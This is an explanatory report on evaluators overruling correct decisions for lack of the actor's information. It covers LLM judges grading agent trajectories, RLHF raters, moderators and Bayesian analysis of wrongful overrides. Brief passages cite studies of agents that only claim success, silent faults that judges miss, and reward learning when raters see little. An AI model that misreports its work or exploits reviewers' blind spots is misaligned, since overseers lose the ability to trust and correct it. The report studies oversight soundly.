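# When evaluators overrule correct decisions because they lack the actor's information

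## What does it mean to be overruled by someone who knows less?

Appeal judges, insurance reviewers, line managers and people who rate AI systems' answers all judge decisions they didn't make, and most of them can reverse those decisions or mark them down. They usually work from a record that contains less information than the person or system had when deciding. Sometimes the missing information is what made the decision right, so a careful reviewer can overturn a correct decision without making an error in reasoning.

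Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and use other software, is tidying a user's project files. It asks whether it may delete a folder of old exports once it has finished a new report, and the user agrees. An hour later, it finishes the report and deletes the folder. A reviewer then reads only the last ten lines of the log, which contain a directory listing, the delete command and a closing message about the clean-up. None of those lines mentions permission, so the reviewer marks the deletion as a serious error. That judgement is reasonable given those ten lines, but it is wrong because the user's agreement appears a few hundred lines earlier.

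The agent in this story is the *actor*, the person or AI system that made the original decision. The reviewer is the *evaluator*, the person, program or AI model that judges the decision and can reverse it, block it or mark it down. An *override* is any adverse verdict that takes effect, such as a veto or a formal reversal. A low mark that later goes into an AI system's training also counts, even though the folder stays deleted. The evaluator's *view* is the part of the case the evaluator sees, which here is the ten lines. The *information gap* is whatever the actor knew when deciding that the evaluator does not know when judging.

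### Trajectories and LLM judges

An AI agent's *trajectory* is the full record of its work on a task. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) represents it as a goal, a series of steps and a final reply. Each step consists of a thought, a tool call (a command to another program) and the resulting observation. Trajectories are tedious to read, so developers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's work. Its instructions are written in ordinary prose. With one prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges, the judge is given the task and the trajectory and must stay neutral, look for errors, explain its reasoning and end with a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. According to *BabelJudge* (2026), the usual alternative is to ask which of two trajectories is better.

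Developers don't have to give an LLM judge the agent's whole trajectory, and many judges read only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk to measure what such judges miss. The desk's written procedure requires the agent to confirm that an order is eligible before refunding it. An agent that skips the check but refunds the correct amount sends the customer the same reply as an agent that followed the procedure. A judge that reads only the request and the reply is therefore as likely to reject the correct run as the faulty one. A more capable judge would do no better, because neither message shows whether the agent made the check.

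### Three kinds of information gap

The deleted folder is a case of *cropped context*, in which the decisive fact is in the record but outside the part the evaluator sees. Similarly, a video clip might show a driver swerving across a solid line but start a second after a child ran into the road, so viewers would need a longer clip to see why the driver swerved.

With *missing history*, the record of the case never contained the fact. A shop assistant refunds a customer who has no receipt, and the new manager reverses the refund, unaware that her predecessor had promised it the week before. The promise isn't in the till log, so she could read every line and still get it wrong; she would have to ask the assistant.

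*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that the actor uses but cannot fully put into words or records. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea in the 1950s, later summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. Suppose an experienced mechanic listens to an engine and refuses to release the car, but can explain only that it sounds wrong. The garage owner sees a clean diagnostic printout and releases the car anyway. Neither a fuller record nor a direct question would give the owner the mechanic's knowledge, so the owner has little basis for judging the objection except how often the mechanic has been right before.

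### Right decisions and good outcomes

Calling an override wrong requires a standard for judging the decision it reverses. This report counts a decision as correct if it was the right one given what the actor knew at the time. Results are a poor substitute for this standard. Suppose a colleague had saved the only copy of a contract in the export folder that morning and told no one. The deletion would do real damage, but it would still be the correct decision, since neither the agent nor the user had any reason to expect a contract there. If the agent had instead deleted the folder without asking, that would have been a bad decision even if the folder happened to hold nothing anybody wanted. The refund issued without an eligibility check was also a bad decision with a good result. Mohammadi calls such a fault *silent* because the episode still ends in the refund that the case required.

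However, an actor cannot make a decision correct by declining to look. Whether to list the folder's contents before deleting it is itself a decision, and skipping that check was an error if what the agent knew made it plainly worthwhile. The standard is also slightly awkward when the evaluator knows more than the actor. A reviewer who had heard about the contract would be right to stop the deletion but should not mark the agent down for attempting it. This problem doesn't arise for the reviewer with ten lines, who knows nothing relevant that the agent did not.

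Crossing the quality of the decision with the evaluator's verdict gives four cases:

| | Evaluator lets the decision stand | Evaluator overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision right, given what the actor knew | Correct approval: the user agreed, and the reviewer reads far enough back to find out | Wrongful override: the user agreed, and the reviewer sees only the last ten lines |
| Decision wrong, given what the actor knew | Wrongful approval: the user never agreed, and the reviewer assumes permission | Correct override: the user never agreed, and the reviewer marks the deletion down |

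The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct decisions that the evaluator flags or overrules, so it describes only the top row. The odds that a particular override was wrong also depend on how often the actor errs. If the evaluator can't get more information, it can often reduce one type of error only by accepting more of the other. For example, a reviewer who approves every deletion never wrongly overrules one, but also approves every unauthorised deletion.

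### Missing information and its look-alikes

An evaluator who sees the entire log may still overrule a correct decision, so a wrongful override does not prove that the evaluator lacked information. The evaluator may lack the skill to read the log and mistake a command that removes one folder for one that empties the disk, or may skim past the line in which the user agreed. Both are failures of judgment, since the relevant fact was visible to the evaluator but did not affect the verdict.

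Other reviewers have all the agent's information and still object because they apply a different standard. A records officer, for example, wants every file kept for audit, while a user wants the disk space. A company may also require agents to get fresh written confirmation at the moment of deletion, so approval given an hour earlier doesn't count even if the reviewer knows about it. In these cases, whether the agent decided correctly depends on which standard bound it and whether it could have known.

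One way to tell the causes apart is to supply the missing facts and see whether the verdict changes. Mohammadi ran something close to this test on a 14-billion-parameter open model, using faulty runs that ended in the same reply as a correct run. The score was the share of faulty runs the judge flagged minus the share of matching correct runs it flagged, so a judge that couldn't distinguish them would score zero. The score was necessarily zero when the judge saw only the request and reply. It rose to 0.69 when the judge saw every step but was still told to assess only the reply, and to 1.00 when it was told to check each step. In that experiment, missing information caused most of the failure, and the instruction to assess only the reply caused the rest.

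In practice, judges wrongly reject work for several reasons, and missing information is only one of them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) sorts the cases in which judges reject successful runs by agents that operate phone apps. In some, the judge lacks information because no screenshot shows the required change, such as an item disappearing from a database. In others, the judge is inattentive, focusing on the final screenshot and overlooking evidence from earlier steps. Some judges apply overly strict criteria, which amounts to using a different rule. One category is harder to classify because the final state looks right, but no screenshot confirms an irreversible action such as a post or a deletion. The record may be incomplete, or the judge may be demanding a standard of proof that nobody had set for the agent.

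Giving an evaluator more information can also make almost no difference. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), LLM judges had to distinguish runs in which an agent truly succeeded from runs in which it only claimed to. They were measured by AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a random true success above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On one benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 0.640 without the full task specification and 0.632 with it, even though the specification gave it more context than the agent had had. The paper's diagnosis is that judges "do not lack information, they fail to use it". This comparison supports that diagnosis only for the specification, because nothing else was varied. On another benchmark, a checklist explaining that read-only calls cannot complete a task that requires writing data raised OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0.394 to 0.537.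 Even a direct hint about what to look for brought the judge only roughly to the level of guessing, which suggests that it lacked skill more than facts. These are older models, and newer ones may use the same hints better.

### Two kinds of expert

Philosophy has a cleaner way to separate knowing more from judging better. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, Ned Hall (2004) discussed why a person's confidence that a coin will land heads should match the coin's objective chance of doing so. Part of the answer depended on what kind of expert chance is. *Vindicating Chance* (Caso 2016) explains that we defer to a *database-expert* because she has substantially more information than we do, and to an *analyst-expert* because she is considerably better at evaluating the relevance of the information she gets. Hall classed chance as an analyst-expert.

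In the folder case, the agent is the database-expert because it has the whole conversation. The reviewer may well be the better analyst, with years of experience of the damage careless deletions can do. There are sensible reasons to give good analysts the power of review, but even a good analyst who sees only part of the conversation is working from bad data.

How should one treat an adviser who judges well but lacks a fact? Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines a weather forecaster who puts the probability of rain at 5%, unaware that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should not adopt her 5%. Nor should you ignore her, given that you trust her judgment about the weather. You should adopt the probability that she would give if she knew about the seeding. Write P for your probabilities, P′ for hers, H for the hypothesis and X for your extra information. Then:

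P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

Full deference would use plain P′(H) on the right-hand side. Elga also considers a forecaster who has plenty of data but is very drunk. Her P′ is itself unreliable, so adding X would not fix it.

The same formula helps show why a reviewer overruled a decision. Let H be the claim that the user wanted the folder gone, and suppose the reviewer gives it a probability of 10% after reading ten lines. If that figure rises to nearly 100% once X includes the two o'clock exchange, the reviewer's judgment is sound and the problem was missing information. If it stays low, the reviewer is weighing the evidence badly. Differences in aims or rules may not show up in these probabilities, because two people can be equally sure that the user consented and still disagree about whether consent was enough.

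### From verdict to training signal

A verdict on an AI system can outlast the case, because developers turn verdicts into training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of trajectories or answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a *reward model* to these choices, a program that predicts how highly raters would value a given piece of behaviour, and then train the system towards behaviour that the reward model scores well. The standard theory assumes that a rater prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 with probability

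σ(β(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the true values of the two trajectories, β measures how reliably the rater picks the better one, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half.

That assumes the rater sees everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out that ChatGPT's users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback without seeing the online content that the model read. Their version of the formula replaces each true value with the rater's estimate of it. This estimate is an average over everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is, given what they can see.

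Suppose deleting the folder with the user's agreement is worth 1, deleting it without agreement is worth −4, leaving it alone is worth 0, and β is 1. A rater who sees the whole log, including the user's agreement, prefers the deletion to inaction about 73% of the time. A rater who sees only the last ten lines and puts the chance of agreement at 10% values the deletion at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 and prefers it about 3% of the time. If developers fit the reward model to the second rater's choices as though that rater had seen the whole log, training pushes the agent away from a deletion that its user had approved.

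## How likely is an override to be wrong, and when is it still justified?

A reviewer who sees only ten lines of a log will sometimes reverse a correct deletion and sometimes stop a bad one. How often each happens depends on how reliable the reviewer and the actor are and how often both are wrong at once. Whether the reviewer should step in also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and overriding can be justified even when most overrides are wrong.

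### Working out the odds

Suppose an actor makes the right choice 90% of the time and its evaluator judges correctly 70% of the time. The actor is deciding whether to take some action, such as deleting a folder, that is equally likely beforehand to be right or wrong. Both are as accurate when the action is right as when it is wrong. Their errors are independent, so the evaluator is no more likely to err when the actor has erred. Assume also that the actor always has enough information to choose correctly, so its errors come from misreading the facts, not bad luck.

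Out of every 1,000 actions the actor decides to take, 900 are then right and 100 are wrong. The evaluator objects to 30% of the right ones, which is 270, and to 70% of the wrong ones, which is 70. If every objection takes effect, there are 340 overrides, and 270 of them, or about 79%, are wrong.

The evaluator overrules 270 of the 900 correct decisions, so its false alarm rate is only 30%. This rate is easy to confuse with the 79%, which is the share of overrides that are wrong.

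Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to adjust:

odds that the action is right = prior odds × actor's likelihood ratio × evaluator's likelihood ratio

= 1 × (0.9/0.1) × (0.3/0.7) = 27/7, or about 3.9 to 1

A likelihood ratio compares how often a verdict occurs when the action is right with how often it occurs when the action is wrong. *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* (Dietrich, 2006) shows that the best way to combine independent votes is to add the logarithms of these ratios, which serve as the votes' weights, and compare the total with a threshold. Prior probabilities and the severity of each kind of error affect the threshold but not the weights. Here the actor's vote has a weight of 2.2 and the evaluator's objection 0.85, so a single evaluator never outweighs the actor on the evidence. Three independent evaluators of the same quality would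 outweigh the actor if they all objected, because their combined weight would be about 2.5 (3 × 0.85).

### Shared errors, extra information and rare mistakes

Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions. If the errors have a positive correlation ρ, the two parties are wrong together more often, and the 0.27 and the 0.07 each fall by 0.137ρ, which is proportionally a larger drop for the 0.07. An evaluator with the actor's blind spots misses the actor's real mistakes, so most of its remaining objections are wrong.

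In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the correlation between LLM judges' errors when choosing the better of two responses. Their results suggest plausible values for ρ. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. It was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open one. These figures describe pairs of judges, so they are only a rough guide to an agent and its reviewer. The pairing of a frontier model with a small one is close to the example in accuracy, though. On the shared test items, the frontier judges were right 89% of the time on average and the small ones 66%.

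| Version of the example | Overrides that are wrong | Odds that the actor is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 79% | 3.9 to 1 |
| Error correlation of 0.07 | 81% | 4.3 to 1 |
| Error correlation of 0.21 | 85% | 5.9 to 1 |
| Error correlation of 0.42 | 95% | 17 to 1 |
| Evaluator catches every error the actor makes | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| Evaluator is 90% accurate, independent errors | 50% | 1 to 1 |
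| Only one action in ten is wrong beforehand, independent errors | 97% | 35 to 1 |

When the actor's and evaluator's errors have a correlation of 0.42, the evaluator objects to 24% of the right actions and only 12% of the wrong ones, so an objection is slight evidence that the action is right. At the other extreme, an evaluator might catch every one of the actor's errors but still be only 70% accurate overall. All its mistakes are then objections to good decisions, and three in four of its overrides are wrong.

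An evaluator may also have information that the actor lacks, in which case its average accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a particular override is right. Suppose the evaluator knows something nearly decisive in a quarter of cases and is 99% accurate in those, but is only 60% accurate in the rest. Its average accuracy is about 70%, yet only 8% of its overrides are wrong in the first group, compared with 86% in the second. If the evaluator can tell which kind of case it is facing, it should overrule freely when it has the nearly decisive information and hesitate otherwise.

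*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. The researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions using further details from the case reports, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these details improved the model's predictions for the judges who beat the algorithm but worsened them for the rest. The successful judges were perhaps better at picking out which details mattered, though the sample is small.

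In the bottom row of the table, bad actions are rare. The evaluator is as skilled as before and its false alarm rate is still 30%, but 97% of its overrides are now wrong because there are so few bad actions to catch. Doctors know this problem from screening for rare diseases. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies it to tools that flag defendants as likely to commit violence, and notes that validation studies of these tools rarely report what share of the flags are correct.

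Coding agents may be a similar case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, most of which are probably for safe, routine commands. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and users refused every harmful one, that approval rate would still imply about 29 refusals of harmless commands for each correct refusal. (Users may of course refuse a harmless command simply because they want something else.)

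### Adding the costs

So far every mistake has counted the same. Suppose instead that a wrongful block does 1 unit of harm and a wrong action does C units. Overruling the actor in all 340 disagreements does 270 units of harm, because it blocks 270 good actions. Deferring in all of them does 70 × C units, because it allows 70 wrong actions. Overruling is the better policy once C exceeds 270/70, or about 3.9. The break-even value of C always equals the odds that the actor is right, which the right-hand column of the table gives for each version of the example.

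Suppose a wrongful block does one unit of harm. If a wrong action does twice as much, deferring causes 140 units of harm and overruling causes 270, so the evaluator should defer. If a wrong action does ten times as much, deferring causes 700 units and overruling still causes 270, so the evaluator should overrule, even though about four of every five overrides will be wrong.

Equivalently, an action should stand only if the probability that it is right exceeds C/(C + 1). This threshold is 67% when C is 2 and 91% when C is 10, so the actor's 79% probability of being right is high enough in the first case but not the second. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, derive the same rule for a manager deciding whether to hire someone, with the cost of a bad hire in place of C and the cost of turning away a good worker in place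 of 1.

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives a more extreme case from evolutionary medicine. An animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing burns 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. At that threshold, 99% of its flights are false alarms, but an animal that fled only when a lion was more likely would do worse.

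So we can't tell whether a policy is bad just from the share of its overrides that are wrong, partly because that share leaves out the bad actions the evaluator lets through. In the main example, the evaluator blocks 270 correct actions and misses 30 wrong ones. If missing a wrong action is ten times as harmful as blocking a correct one, the total harm is 270 + 300 = 570. An evaluator who blocks only the 20 most blatant errors makes no wrong overrides but lets 80 wrong actions pass, for a total harm of 800.

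The share is also a poor guide to how strict an evaluator is. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes a hypothetical in which police search blue drivers when the chance of guilt reaches 25% but red drivers only when it reaches 30%. Searches of blue drivers still succeed more often, because low-risk drivers are easier to recognise in the blue group and those the police search are therefore likelier to be guilty. Similarly, a reviewer who overrules too readily but has clear-cut cases can have a better record than a careful colleague whose cases are all close.

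A justified policy is not necessarily a good one in absolute terms. If a fuller view raised the evaluator's accuracy from 70% to 90%, the total loss at ten to one would fall from 570 to 190. Most of the original loss therefore comes from the evaluator's poor information rather than its decision to err on the side of blocking. The justification also depends on the value of C. A company that sets C at ten and a user who sets it at two can agree on every probability and still disagree about every one of these overrides because their standards differ.

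### The actor's choice as evidence

An evaluator who considers only its own view would give the disputed action a 30% chance of being right. Taking into account that a reliable actor chose the action raises this to 79%. The actor's choice is easy to leave out because it looks like the thing under review rather than evidence. The reviewer in the earlier example read ten lines of the log and put the chance that the user had agreed at 10%. If that estimate ignored the agent's record, learning that an actor with a likelihood ratio of 9 had chosen to delete should raise it to 50%, before anyone reads the rest of the log.

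Philosophers discuss the same step as a question of whom to trust when people disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) defines a *likelihood superior* as someone more likely than you to answer a given question correctly, for instance 90% likely when you are 80% likely. It lists the factors that give someone this advantage, including evidence, background knowledge, time, attentiveness and freedom from bias. An actor may have better evidence while the evaluator is better placed on several of the other factors.

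A more practical idea in the same article is to compare two people only on the questions where they disagree. Janice and Danny get almost the same grades in mathematics. When their homework answers have differed, she has been right 40% of the time, he has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20%. The next time they differ, Danny should therefore give each answer a 40% chance of being right. An organisation that records how its disputed decisions turn out can get the equivalent of the 79% without assuming independence or estimating anyone's general accuracy.

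The actor's choice is evidence that the action was right only to the extent that the actor would have chosen differently if it were wrong. An actor who is guessing is equally likely to take the action whether it is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evaluator should keep its estimate that the action was right at 30%. Overruling a guesser is therefore usually correct. An evaluator who doesn't know whether an actor is guessing can test the actor's past decisions statistically for signs of extra knowledge.

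An actor's decision is also weaker evidence when his aims differ from the evaluator's. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a headquarters that has authority over investment and must choose how much discretion to give a local manager, who knows the market better but may steer the decision towards his own interests. Suppose the manager expands whenever expansion is right for the company and also in half the cases when it is wrong. Even if he knows the market very well, his decision to expand then has a likelihood ratio of only 2, which would raise the evaluator's probability that expansion is right from 30% to 46%.

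Shared bias matters most when others back the actor up. A second, independent agent as reliable as the first would raise the odds in the main example from 3.9:1 to 35:1, enough to let the action stand even if the required odds were 10:1. A second agent with the same blind spots would raise them much less. Hossain and colleagues tested three frontier judges from different companies, each 91–93% accurate, and found that they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the paper's measure, the three provided about as much statistical information as 1.4 independent judges.

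Even an actor with perfect information and the same aims as its evaluator may fail to communicate what it knows. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the human operator cannot see this. She values a safe retrieval at 430 and a hazardous one at −840, so she should intervene if the chance of a hazard exceeds 430/1270, about 34%. She believes the chance is only 30% and lets the robot proceed.

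The robot could ask her to review the action, at a cost of 100. If she treats such requests as routine, her estimate will stay at 30% and she will approve, so the robot has no reason to ask and the stack falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the request alone raises her estimate to 100% and she stops the retrieval. The evaluator can learn from a signal only if she has reason to think it would have been absent had the facts been different. This condition applies to wrongful overrides as well as to wrongful approvals like this one.

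### When new information changes nothing

Learning that a reliable actor chose the action moves the evaluator from 30% to 79% whatever the costs are. At two to one this changes what the evaluator should do, and at ten to one it does not. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, measure the difference with a quantity they call *boundary regret*, the loss from keeping an action after learning new information. Let a be the best action under the original beliefs b, and let b′ be the beliefs after the new information arrives. Then:

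boundary regret = V(b′) − r(a)·b′

V(b′) is the expected reward of the best action under the new beliefs b′, and r(a)·b′ is the expected reward of sticking with action a. The difference between them is zero unless the new beliefs make another action better than a.

In the main example, the evaluator starts at 30%, and blocking is its best option. After it learns the actor's choice, blocking has an expected reward of −0.79, because it has a 79% chance of losing a good action. Allowing the action has an expected reward of −0.21 × C.

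- At two to one, allowing is worth −0.41. The boundary regret of still blocking is −0.41 − (−0.79) = 0.38, or a little over a third of the cost of a wrongful block.
- At ten to one, allowing is worth −2.06. Blocking is still best, so the boundary regret is zero.

The value of consulting a source is the average boundary regret over everything one might learn from it. Shah and colleagues restate this old result from decision theory and prove it in the proof-checking language Lean. An evaluator inclined to object at two to one would find that the actor had chosen the action 34% of the time, with a boundary regret of 0.38 in those cases, so learning the actor's choice is worth 0.34 × 0.38, or 0.13 units. At ten to one it is worth nothing, although the actor is just as well informed.

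The same thing happens with real experts. Shah and colleagues paired an automated chest X-ray classifier with five radiologists, who had each looked for five conditions in 500 images, giving 25 reader-task pairs. For each pair, they took the classifier's probability as the original belief and estimated how the radiologist's reading should change it. They used the majority view of the other four radiologists as the correct answer. They scored the decisions under three reward schemes that differed only in how much a correct positive or negative call was worth.

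| Reward scheme | Call the condition present above | Strongest disagreements with zero boundary regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct calls worth the same | 1/2 | 11.2% |
| Correct positive worth five times as much | 1/6 | 28.3% |
| Correct negative worth five times as much | 5/6 | 97.4% |

The "strongest disagreements" are the tenth of cases in which the radiologist's reading disagreed most with the classifier. Under the third scheme, an average of 97.4% of them had no value for the decision. The radiologists were as informative as under the other schemes, because the images and readings were the same. But the classifier rarely gave probabilities near 5/6, so a reading seldom moved the estimate across that threshold, and in 18 of the 25 pairs none did.

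These estimates depend on well-calibrated beliefs. When the researchers distorted the beliefs in a simulation, up to about half of the cases with no real boundary regret appeared to have some. The X-ray study was also retrospective, so it doesn't show what would happen if a hospital worked this way.

Predicted boundary regret can help decide which cases to review when time is scarce. With equal rewards and enough time to review 10% of cases, choosing them by predicted boundary regret improved the average reward by 0.088. Choosing the cases in which the radiologist would add the most predictive information improved it by 0.046, barely better than the 0.039 from choosing at random. Under the third scheme, no practical method gained more than about 0.003. When the researchers selected cases assuming equal rewards but scored the results under the second scheme, they picked none of the cases that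 the correct ranking would have picked, for any share of cases reviewed up to 20%.

All of these calculations assume a fixed list of possible actions. An evaluator who can only block or allow should sometimes block a decision that is probably correct, but many evaluators could ask a question first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) analysed the equivalent choice for doctors, who can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test. Testing is worthwhile only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds.

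Suppose asking the actor would settle the matter, at a loss of 0.1 units compared with 1 for a wrongful block. If wrongly allowing an action is ten times as bad as wrongly blocking one, asking is the best choice whenever the probability that the action is right lies between 10% and 99%. At a probability of 79%, overruling has an expected loss of 0.79. Even if wrongly allowing an action is only twice as bad, asking is better than deferring, which has an expected loss of 0.41 at that probability. Asking has less of an advantage when the actor can't give a useful answer, as with the mechanic who can explain only that the engine sounds wrong.

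## How do people's verdicts change when they are shown the missing context?

Researchers have measured how often extra information changes a verdict by having people judge the same items with and without it. Several of the older experiments, from 2020 and 2021, used online comments. In these experiments, the actor is the commenter, the evaluator is a paid rater, and the override is a label such as "abusive" or "toxic", which could get the comment removed on a real platform.

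### Tweets and Wikipedia comments

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowd workers decide whether 8,018 English tweets were abusive. The workers first saw each tweet below all the earlier tweets the researchers could retrieve from its thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the tweets alone. Each time, three people judged each tweet and the majority decided. The majority verdict was "abusive" for 18% of the tweets shown alone, but only 10% of those shown with the conversation.

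Much of the difference came from friendly swearing. One tweet that reads like somebody angrily hanging up the phone was a joking reply to a person who had just described the furious call they were about to make. The correlation between swear words and the "abusive" label was 0.77 when workers saw tweets alone and 0.39 when they also saw the conversation.

A year earlier, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had found the opposite in 250 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. One group of raters saw only the comment, and another also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. Context raised the share of comments rated toxic from 4.4% to 6.4%. "Great argument!", for instance, looks less friendly when one sees that it answers an insult. In a second sample, raters called 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic without context, and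 1.5% of 10,000 different comments toxic with it.

| | Tweets | Wikipedia comments (first sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged when seen alone | 1,472 of 8,018 (18.4%) | 11 of 250 (4.4%) |
| Flagged when seen in context | 800 of 8,018 (10.0%) | 16 of 250 (6.4%) |
| Flags that context removed | At least 672 (46% of the original flags) | 4 (36% of the original flags) |
| Flags that context added | Not reported | 9 |

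Only 13 of the 250 Wikipedia labels (5.2%) changed when raters saw the context. But if the labels given in context are correct, 4 of the 11 flags that raters gave without it were false alarms. Context can therefore raise the total number of flags even when a large share of the original flags were wrong.

### Why the totals moved in opposite directions

The amount of context probably isn't the main reason the Twitter and Wikipedia results differ, although the Twitter raters saw whole threads and the Wikipedia raters saw only one earlier comment. Among the 3,493 tweets with only one earlier tweet, the share labelled abusive still fell from 20% to 12% when raters saw the earlier tweet. Context lowered the share by about eight percentage points at every thread length. Menini and colleagues report that tweets in longer threads seemed less abusive in context, but those tweets also seemed less abusive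 alone.

A follow-up by much of the Wikipedia team, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), supports the same conclusion. New raters judged 10,000 comments that earlier raters had seen without context, this time with only the previous comment added. For example, "Keep the hell out" seems hostile unless the reader knows that somebody had asked for the title of a film. The share of raters who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. Some of those changes are probably noise, because about ten raters judged each comment without context and only five judged it with context, and the two groups of raters came from different platforms. The majority label stayed the same for 94.7% of comments.

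A better explanation is how many comments look bad in the first place. Context can remove a flag only from a comment that raters have flagged, and can add one only to a comment that they have passed. On Wikipedia it removed 36% of the flags and added flags to 9 of the other 239 comments, or 3.8%. If the same two rates had applied on Twitter, where raters flagged 18.4% of tweets seen alone, the total would have changed by:

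(0.816 × 3.8%) − (0.184 × 36%) = 3.1 − 6.7 = −3.6 percentage points

So the number of abusive labels would have fallen on Twitter even if context had worked exactly as it did on Wikipedia. With these rates, context lowers the total whenever raters flag more than about 9% of comments seen alone. (The 36% comes from only 11 comments, so this is a rough figure.)

The actual fall on Twitter was 8.4 points, so the platforms must differ in other ways too. Casual swearing is one likely difference. Another is that the tweets came from an older collection, and many had since disappeared. Menini and colleagues could retrieve only 38% of those originally labelled abusive, compared with 55% of the rest. If the worst tweets were the most likely to disappear, the sample overrepresented tweets that only looked abusive. On Wikipedia, raters in early trials tended to ignore long threads, so Pavlopoulos and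 colleagues showed one earlier comment and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the one under review. That question may have had the opposite effect by making the raters who answered it more alert to toxicity.

Abuse that is visible only in context is common in some places. *Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025) describes a collection of about 25,000 Reddit comments. Annotators read the thread before each comment and recorded whether they had needed it. They had needed it for a third of the abusive comments. One of these just says "No u", in a chain of replies that began with a homophobic insult. A moderator who reads comments without the thread could miss many of these, though the figure doesn't measure how many harmless comments the same moderator would wrongly remove.

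### People who rate assistants' answers

Raters who see less of a conversation can judge it more generously. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had crowd workers judge replies from 40 chats in which one person wanted a film and another, playing an automated assistant, recommended one. The workers saw either zero, three or seven earlier messages, and they rated more replies relevant and useful when they saw zero. This makes sense because a rater who doesn't know that the user asked for a comedy has no reason to object to a thriller.

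Siro and colleagues then tried three short substitutes for the missing history. The table shows how well raters agreed with one another, measured by kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Shown with the current exchange | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
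| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request for a film | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Raters agreed less about relevance when they saw no history. Showing them the summary restored about two-fifths of the lost agreement, and showing them the user's first request restored all of it, partly because people in these chats rarely changed their minds about what they wanted. When raters judged usefulness, seeing the full history reduced agreement. These raters also saw the user's next message, which sometimes conflicted with the history, as when users said they would watch a film they had already seen.

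But agreement among raters doesn't show that their verdicts are right, because raters who all lack the same fact can make the same mistake. Siro and colleagues couldn't check which verdicts were right because they had no ratings from the people who had asked for the films.

In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues studied a different kind of missing context, information about the user. Raters compared two AI models' answers to vague questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" Some raters also saw invented details about the person asking, such as that they had high blood pressure. The answers were the same with and without these details. Each pair of models answered 100 questions, with three raters per question.

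Without the context, raters preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama 3.1 405B by 59% to 38%, with 4% ties. When they saw the context, the split was 46% to 36%, with 18% ties. Results for GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash barely changed. Across the experiments, mentions of style, tone or length in raters' written reasons fell by five to seven percentage points. This suggests that some of the original preferences were based on presentation because raters had little else to go on. But raters who saw the context also had to check each answer against it before choosing, so the extra information may not explain the whole change.

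The user's circumstances matter more when the advice could hurt somebody. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to score health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a seven-point safety scale. The researchers did not validate these scores against human experts. Without a user profile, o3 gave the advice about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users, such as people with heavy debts and nobody to help them, it gave the same advice about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with few vulnerabilities, it gave 5 to 6. A judge who assumes an average user is therefore too lenient about advice to some people and slightly too harsh about advice to others.

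In both experiments, the models hadn't seen the user's circumstances either. An answer that looks worse once the rater learns about the user's high blood pressure may still have been reasonable given what the model knew. It may be fairer to criticize the model for not asking about the user's circumstances.

### Radiologists and the patient's history

None of these experiments could independently establish the right verdict. In radiology, a biopsy or a later scan can often show whether the patient had the disease. Calling a healthy woman back for more tests is the same kind of false alarm as flagging a correct decision, although the radiologist isn't overruling anyone.

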